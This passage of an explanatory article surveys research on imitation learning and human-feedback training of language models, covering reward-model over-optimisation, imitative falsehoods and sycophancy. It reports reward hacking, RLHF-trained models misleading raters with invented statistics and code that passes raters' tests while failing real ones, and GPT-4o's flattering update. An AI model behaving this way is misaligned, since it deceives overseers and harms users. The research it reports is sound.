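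Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and questioned this explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. Its accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training data contained only known facts.

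To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some names resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were losing accuracy because fine-tuning taught it to guess, both kinds of name should do equal damage, because the model has no basis for its answer in either case. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real cities had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers. In a test with 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance, the loss rose steadily with resemblance, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. They conclude that new facts mostly interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may put Milan there too.

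This weakens the case that copying answers teaches a model to guess, but does not refute it. A model that learned to guess only about names that look like real cities would produce much the same pattern. Kaplan and colleagues also count an error only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their main measure provides little evidence about how readily a model guesses about things it never knew. The comparison with slow stacking applies to those guesses.

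The proposed fix, *self-distillation*, begins by fine-tuning the model briefly on known facts and saving a copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the saved copy's predictions. Accuracy on the held-out facts falls by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learns the new facts almost as well as it does without self-distillation. In a more realistic test with 15,000 varied instructions, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the penalty and 7.4 without it. If a model can learn the missing facts without losing old ones, it is no longer too weak to imitate human answers that depend on those facts.

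### Small models that copy larger ones

The mismatch in knowledge can be much larger when the demonstrator is another model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that these models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

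Crowdworkers compared the answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. The results were very different on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training data | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad sample of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

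ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation lowered the small models' scores, but their style moved close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the original open model also wrote one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method followed the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout.

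The log-probability score helps to explain the difference. Lists and a confident tone recur in thousands of training examples, so even a small model can learn to predict them, whereas a particular fact may appear only once. Like the robot in the stacking example, these models copied the parts of ChatGPT's behaviour that they could manage. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar difference within a single model. When they fine-tuned only the attention layers, which carry information between words, the model learned the right answer format but only 1% of the new facts.

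Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the drop from 17 to 10 exaggerates the loss of knowledge, partly because the model was trained to converse and then tested on questions that need answers of only a few words. The question-and-answer data taught the model something useful, so imitating a stronger model can work for a narrow skill. Using a larger open model helped far more than adding imitation data. The imitation models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

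Training these models on crowdworkers' ratings could have rewarded the same confident errors, because the crowdworkers lacked expertise or time and often preferred answers that merely sounded right.

### Errors that compound

A robot or a language model makes many decisions in a row, and each affects the situation it faces next. Driving demonstrations mostly show the car in its lane. If the learner steers slightly wrong, its view of the road is one that few demonstrations contain, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

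*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple calculation. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and after its first error it is lost for good. If the first error comes at step $t$, it loses the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\approx\frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

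as long as $\epsilon H$ is small. With one error per thousand steps, the learner loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task. If it could recover immediately after each error, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state it for *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary imitation applied to a sequence of decisions. Let $L$ be the rate at which the learner's choice differs from the expert's in situations that the expert reaches, and let $R$ be the largest total reward the task can give. Up to a constant factor, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

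$$R\,H\,L.$$

If every step can earn up to one point, then $R=H$ and the bound grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell showed that this quadratic growth does occur in some tasks with only three possible situations.

Foster and colleagues found that the square is often avoidable without any new kind of data. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and then multiplies over the steps, whereas they train with log-probability and analyse whole demonstrations. When the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and one set of parameters governs every step, a long demonstration tests the same rule many times. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task then shrinks with the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the task's length. A departure can lower the score by at most $R$, so with one point per step the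 shortfall grows only in proportion to $H$. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator relatively worse. Their simplified language-generation tests gave mostly similar results, though less clear ones.

The square returns if the learner needs a separate rule for each step. It can also return when the expert's choices vary at random, as people's answers do, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Most importantly, the reassuring result requires the learner to be able to represent the expert, so it does not cover a weak predictor. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that in practice experts often use richer representations than the learner has.

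*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that next-token prediction can leave a weak predictor with a larger error than the best predictor its design allows, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of next-token prediction can keep this growth roughly proportional to length, but no next-token objective can do better in general. Other methods could in principle keep the factor constant.

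### Corrections on the model's own attempts

Much of this trouble arises because the demonstrations show only situations the expert gets into. The usual fix is to collect data in the situations the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these corrections to the dataset, retrains the learner on all the data, and repeats. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road now gets examples of steering back. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in a kart-racing game, where a person supplied the corrections, and in Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program did.

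How much corrections help depends on how much a mistake can lose. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues give a bound for DAgger in which $\mu$ replaces $R$, so the shortfall grows in proportion to $\mu H$. If an expert can recover from any single steering error with little loss, $\mu$ is small and the shortfall no longer grows with $H^2$. If one error sends the car off a cliff, corrections are no better than ordinary demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training.

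A weak learner also has to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes matter. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) argues that it cannot learn this from demonstrations alone, because the answer depends on what happens after the mistake, so it has to act and observe the consequences. The paper adds that the expert's path may be a poor place to practise, because an expert may be able to walk a tightrope where the learner would fall. The learner does better if its practice includes situations reached by good strategies that it can carry out. Corrections have the same limit, and do not help the robot with the blocks if the person always tells it to move faster.

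With language models, developers can likewise keep training by imitation but fit the demonstrations to the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half of the facts were unknown to the model. They replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model as before. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% and stayed there during long training, while the accuracy of a model trained on the original answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

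This change requires a lot of computation, since Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times per question to determine which questions it could answer correctly. It also reduces the number of correct answers. At its best point in training, the model trained on relabelled answers answered 58.7% of the questions, getting about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling is better if errors do real harm, but worse if lucky guesses are useful and wrong ones are harmless.

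## What happens when the predictor is strong enough to fool the rater?

Ratings suit a weak predictor because a rater can reward the best response the predictor can manage, even one that no person would give. Ratings become less reliable as the predictor gets better at finding highly rated responses. Some of these responses are rated highly only because the rater made a mistake, and training reinforces them along with the good ones.

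### How selection favours overrated responses

If a rating is true quality plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to quality, ratings of randomly chosen responses are right on average. But a program that compares many responses and keeps the top-rated one favours both good responses and responses whose errors raised their ratings. Most winners have some of both advantages, and the more responses the program compares, the more the winner's error tends to raise its rating.

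Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect when quality and error both follow a normal distribution. If the average response has a quality and rating of zero, the expected quality of a response with rating $\hat x$ is

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

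Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the rating error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 0.8 of the variance in ratings, so on average a fifth of any lead in the ratings comes from error.

| Responses compared | Rating of the winner | True quality of the winner | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
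| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

More search still improves the winner here, though by less than the ratings suggest. True quality falls only if the errors are less well behaved, for example if they are rare and very large, like the error in rating the persuasive false answer in the tenant example, or if they grow as responses become less familiar. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

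### Two sources of error

A reward model adds its own error to the rater's. With $q$ for true quality, $r$ for the rating and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score,

$$\hat r-q=(\hat r-r)+(r-q).$$

A predictor can be rewarded for exploiting the reward model's errors, without fooling the rater. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The predictor then kept apologising until the training run collapsed. Raters had not asked for apologies, and more ratings of apologetic answers would probably have corrected the reward model.

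The second bracket is the person's own error. Collecting more ratings from the same people under the same conditions does not reduce it, because they will repeat the mistake and the reward model will learn it more exactly. It is also harder to notice than the reward model's error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people can reject a bad response that fooled only the reward model, provided they recognise it as bad.

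### Errors of the reward model

Gao and colleagues isolated the first kind of error by replacing the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used each one to improve a language model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection.

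They measured how far the language model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the model they started with. For best-of-N, that divergence is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The gold score followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it, and each method has its own values. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls more gently. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with $N$ up to 1,000, then found that it also fit data with $N$ up to 60,000.

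Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so training could go further before quality fell. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to answers that differ from the ones the reward model saw in training.

The distance $d$ is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, because some of the movement is unrelated to the score.

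*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

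$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They treat the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, no method can expect to do better than picking the best of those, which lies about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. A separate argument shows that a predictor within divergence $K$ of its starting point can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

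The test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the gain slowly. When data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, comparisons.

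Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate reward model is often not a safer one to train against. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, some giving a verdict at once and others writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold evaluator about human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons.

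With 4-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer trained by the reasoning judge reached 803 on the gold evaluator's Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a score, but dropped to 501 by step 460. The writer trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two types of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold evaluator is itself a model, and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Even so, the reversal shows the weakness of testing a judge on a fixed set of human stories, which does not measure how well the judge evaluates the stories a model writes after training against it.

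### Do larger predictors exploit the reward model more?

Christiano's claim implies that a stronger predictor will exploit its rater more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training. But the two models had almost the same gap between predicted and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance $d$.

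Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts. A weak grader gave credit for each listed criterion that a response seemed to meet, and a reference panel checked the credits. The panel rejected about 39% of newly awarded credits at the first checkpoint, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. The larger models still earned higher scores from the panel.

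In these experiments, over-optimisation depended more on how far training went and how good the grader was than on the size of the predictor. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the trends could break down once models are capable enough to do so.

### Errors of the human rater

Experiments with a gold model cannot detect the second kind of error, because the gold model is right by definition. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) encountered it with real raters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human judgements for each task. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% in its Reddit summaries.

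Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They liked a program that copied the first three sentences of the source even more. Copying has an advantage, since a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 news and 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. A model also trained on human summaries copied much less, but only 20 of its news summaries and 11 of its Reddit summaries were accurate.

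The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues doubt that accuracy alone explains such a strong preference for copied summaries over human ones. They suggest that raters found it quick to check whether a sentence appeared in the source, and did this instead of judging the whole summary. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the preference came from this shortcut.

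Wen and colleagues used tasks with known correct answers, so they could count the raters' mistakes. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers first trained 7-billion-parameter models by imitation, then applied RLHF. For the question task they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming they simulated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

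Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. RLHF made the models' answers barely more correct.

| Raters' judgements, before and after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
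|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. Raters put in at least as much effort on the later model's output. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

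After RLHF, the models were better at arguing for wrong answers. Before it, a model might switch answers partway through an argument, which raters noticed. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics that raters found convincing. The models' programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on running their own simple tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but only the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote.

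In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness. Answers improved, and the wrong ones misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the deception. However, their reward for programs was a stand-in they designed, and they did not test how raters with more time or skill would have done.

### Flattery

Chatbot users also rate the chatbot, and they may rate agreement more highly than it deserves. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

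The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as the new reward. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the positive signals from users. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the buttons contributed.

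Measurements from 2026 still find sycophancy, and its extent depends on the model and the user's phrasing. *SWAY* (2026) scores each model's sycophancy while varying the form of a user's message and how firmly the user commits to a view. On one dataset, plain statements of medium commitment produced scores of 0.68 for Mistral, 0.64 for Llama, 0.42 for Gemma and about 0.2 for three Claude models. Questions produced lower scores for all of them. The Claude models scored higher, between 0.34 and 0.51, when a user gave a firm instruction.

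These scores measure sycophancy in finished models, so they don't show where it came from. People often agree with each other in writing, so a model could learn some of it by imitation. Developers can also use rewards to reduce it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation describes a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy.

### Rating after the consequences are known

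One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that many ratings are predictions. A shopper who rates a sales chatbot at the end of a conversation is guessing how well the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. A shopper who is told that a television has 8K resolution is pleased and gives a good rating, even if the claim is false. Training on such ratings favours a chatbot that exaggerates good features and leaves out bad ones.

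In their method, the shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result of the purchase, and the shopper gives a rating only after that. The simulator must not see the conversation. It may still be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot's claims can't change its errors, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them.

Liang and colleagues tested this in an artificial marketplace with ten products per scenario and eight features per product. A 70-billion-parameter language model simulated the shoppers, and its choices supplied the training data for chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings left shoppers satisfied but with the wrong product. Those trained with hindsight served the simulated shoppers better. In a study with human participants, they also matched purchases to people's needs better and left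 people more satisfied.

Shopping suits this method because the buyer soon finds out what the television can do. Simulating the effects of a diet over several years would be much harder. A person can also be satisfied with an outcome for the wrong reason. A tenant who recovers half of a deposit may rate the advice highly without learning that better advice would have recovered all of it.

### Slower ratings

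Christiano's overseer, Hugh, spends hours on a rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* also allows him assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. With a chess program, he could examine its choices of which lines to explore, which are easier to judge than its final move. Christiano accepts that the machine takes only actions that look good to both it and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good its decisions can be.

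Slow ratings are expensive, so a developer can collect only a few. The developer can also collect many quick judgements and train a model to predict from them what people would say after longer thought. The model can correct a bias that shows up as a difference between quick and slow judgements of the same items, such as a first impression that favours confident answers, but not a bias that remains after long thought. It may also fail on new responses that look good at first for a different reason.

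The question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence about slow ratings. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from evaluators who had no time limit, but training the model against it still led raters who had three minutes to accept many more wrong answers. The evaluators had judged arguments written by people and GPT-4, not by the model in training. Slow judgements of that model's own arguments might have helped more, but people would have had to keep supplying new ones as the model changed.

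### Renewed expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a method that repeatedly collects new feedback from an expert. The developer trains the model against a grader that stands in for the expert, and stops when the expert's scores start to fall. The expert then assesses fresh responses in writing, and the developer updates the grader and resumes training. In their main experiments with fine-tuned graders, Ye and Benton updated the grader at fixed intervals instead.

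The "expert" was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories written by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, but needed on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The table gives the share of those gains achieved by methods that used fewer expert judgements.

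| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Given new written grading rules | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning worked much better than new rules. For the plans, new rules did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Graders trained only on the expert's numbers were easier to exploit than those also trained on the written explanations. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse over-optimisation once it had happened, so it is risky to wait too long before consulting the expert.

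Gao and colleagues had predicted such a benefit. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning gains the term $\beta d\ln k$. Each doubling of the number of stages then adds the same amount, so going from 8 stages to 16 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across stages, and it must fail if the stages become too short.

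Both results concern the reward model's error. Ye and Benton define success as a high score from the expert, so their experiment cannot detect responses that fool the expert too. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the responses repetitive, and the researchers had to choose when to stop training. If the expert shares the weaknesses of the raters in the programming experiment, fresh feedback will train the reward model to reproduce those weaknesses more accurately.

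### Approval for each internal step

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano also suggests a way to stop the machine from looking for errors made by the rater, Hugh. A machine that simply maximises approval might find an action that Hugh overrates and take it. Christiano imagines a machine that also chooses its internal steps by approval, including which calculations to run. Hugh would disapprove of a calculation meant to find gaps in his judgement, so the machine would not run it. According to Arbital, such a machine "wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings."

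This argument assumes that Hugh can recognise such a calculation when he sees one, and that the machine's design lets his approval govern its thinking. Approval cannot govern every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve also takes steps. Christiano answers that simple rules can handle the lowest level, provided that the machine adopted them for reasons Hugh would accept. But a machine following a rule can exploit a rater without searching for weaknesses. A habit of writing confidently may survive training because confident answers scored well, even though no single step would look objectionable to Hugh.

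The experiments in this section do not test Christiano's suggestion, because they scored finished responses, verdicts or purchases, and training could reinforce any internal process that led to a high score. In the same post, Christiano considered a similar method, which searches over possible machines, treats them as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour. He wrote that this would give a designer no control over a machine's internal workings, and that machines that maximised approval in tests might not do so elsewhere. At the time, he thought people were unlikely to build advanced AI this way.

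Christiano also expected approval-directed machines to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, he thought, the machine would merely do careless work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of hiding it. Wen and colleagues found otherwise in experiments with hurried raters. Models trained on the raters' flawed approval gave wrong answers that were harder to recognise. A detector that had almost perfectly identified faults deliberately planted in another model's programs did little better than chance on programs written by these models.

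## Is a predictor that can imitate people well accurate and safe?

If a predictor can fool its raters, its developer could instead train it to imitate people, provided it is strong enough to do so well. But the predictor will copy people's mistakes, and the developer has to trust it to act like a person in situations that the training data do not cover.

### Imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. One is that the model has not learned its training text well enough. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave 1,241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication from that text. A stronger predictor makes fewer errors of this kind. The other is that the model has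 learned the text well, and the text makes the false answer likely. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, a claim that people write. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an *imitative falsehood*. A stronger imitator should produce more of them.

Their results fit this prediction. In most of the model families, the largest models were the least truthful, and the largest model in one open family was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception, so the form of the questions probably doesn't explain the trend.

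The best model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, while a person who could use the internet did so on 94%. "No comment" counted as truthful, but only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues discarded many draft questions that it consistently got right.

These figures describe models trained mostly to imitate web text, and they don't show how models perform in 2026. Models released soon afterwards, including one OpenAI trained on human preferences, did better but still much worse than the person. Lin and colleagues expected training on other objectives to help more than making imitators larger.

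### Honest answers and predicted human answers

Even if a developer removes every mistake from the training answers, the predictor could learn either of two rules that fit them: say what is true, or say what a person would say. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post on joint work with Christiano, compares two models that differ only in which rule they follow. Both build the same internal picture of the world and deduce the same facts from it. The honest model translates the question into its internal language, checks it against those facts and translates the result back into words. The imitating model treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a person would type in reply.

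For example, suppose two models are given a company's accounts and asked whether any money is missing. If an auditor would notice the theft, both models answer yes. If an auditor would miss it but the honest model detects it, the honest model answers yes and the mimic answers no. The two models score the same on questions that people answer correctly, but the mimic scores better on questions that people get wrong, because the honest model loses log-probability whenever the person was mistaken.

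A preference for simplicity may also favour the mimic. A learner that prefers short descriptions halves a model's initial probability for each extra bit needed to specify it, so 20 extra bits make a model about a million times less likely initially. The honest model needs a dictionary that links its internal language to English, while the mimic only needs to find where the person's reply is recorded. But a representation of the world that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, which the honest model could reuse. The post describes this as plausible but gives two ways it could fail. The model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make the dictionary hard to extract, or the dictionary might include people's mistakes, which a model that copied it would repeat.

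Christiano's proposed remedy gives the model both outputs but leaves out its description of the person. The learner may fill that gap only with a description that makes the two outputs agree on the training data. Any such description must contain the link between words and facts, so the learner does not have to specify that part separately. The hope is that this saving offsets what it takes to specify the dictionary.

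The post then describes several ways to defeat the scheme. One revised version requires agreement on every possible question that the person would understand. A description of a person who understands nothing meets that requirement automatically, a problem the post treats as close to fatal for that version. All of this reasoning assumes an idealised learner that picks the shortest description, and real networks may be biased towards other descriptions.

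### Imitators that exceed their sources

An imitator reproduces the mistakes that people share, but mistakes that differ from person to person can cancel out. Suppose ten chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that none of the others would make. In their pooled games, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 6%. An ideal imitator that samples from this distribution plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always chooses the most probable move, it plays the best move every time. But if all ten players are prone to the same blunder, that blunder has a probability of 60%, and choosing the most probable move means always making it.

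Developers use a setting called *temperature* to control how a model chooses its response. At temperature 1 the model samples from the distribution it has learned, and near zero it almost always gives the most probable response. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that an ideal imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its sources if every source is equally likely to respond in each context, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the sources, which can beat the best of them.

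Zhang and colleagues tested this with three small models trained on games from the chess website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data gave the moves as text, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not outperform the players it was trained on. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, whereas a 1500 player's errors are less random. In common positions, the moves in the stronger players' games did vary less.

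Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably where weak players tend to blunder. Zhang and colleagues caution that the improvement comes from removing errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

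The vote fails on the questions in *TruthfulQA* because so many people share the misconceptions they test. Lin and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, and the most probable answer was often the common misconception.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote on facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a random fifth of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote. With 100 experts, the model's most probable answer was correct more than 80% of the time. When sampled at temperature 1, its answers were about as accurate as the experts'. The experts' errors were independent, which is the best case for a vote.

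An imitator can also beat its sources at temperature 1 if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. Over an equal mix of questions, each gets half right. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the answers about law and the doctor 90% of those about medicine, an imitator of the pooled answers gets

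$$0.9(0.9)+0.1(0.1)=0.82$$

of the questions right in both fields. Abreu and colleagues give the general condition for two experts: over the test questions, the expert who is more likely to answer a question must also tend to be the better one at it. In their simulation, a model could reach high accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, given enough experts who wrote mainly about their own subjects.

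Abreu and colleagues also describe how an imitator could answer questions that none of its sources can. If one person knows which town a writer was born in, and another knows which country the town is in, a model that has learned both facts and how to combine such facts could name the country. A vote among the sources can't produce this answer, because nobody in the training data has given it. The model has to learn to combine facts, which is a simpler rule than memorising every answer separately.

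### Choosing whom to imitate

The lawyer and doctor example works because the question itself indicates who is probably answering. A developer can strengthen the indication by adding text to the context, which is known as *conditioning* the predictor. If $z$ is the added text and $f_i$ is the distribution of responses from source $i$, then

$$p(y\mid x,z)=\sum_i P(i\mid x,z)\,f_i(y\mid x).$$

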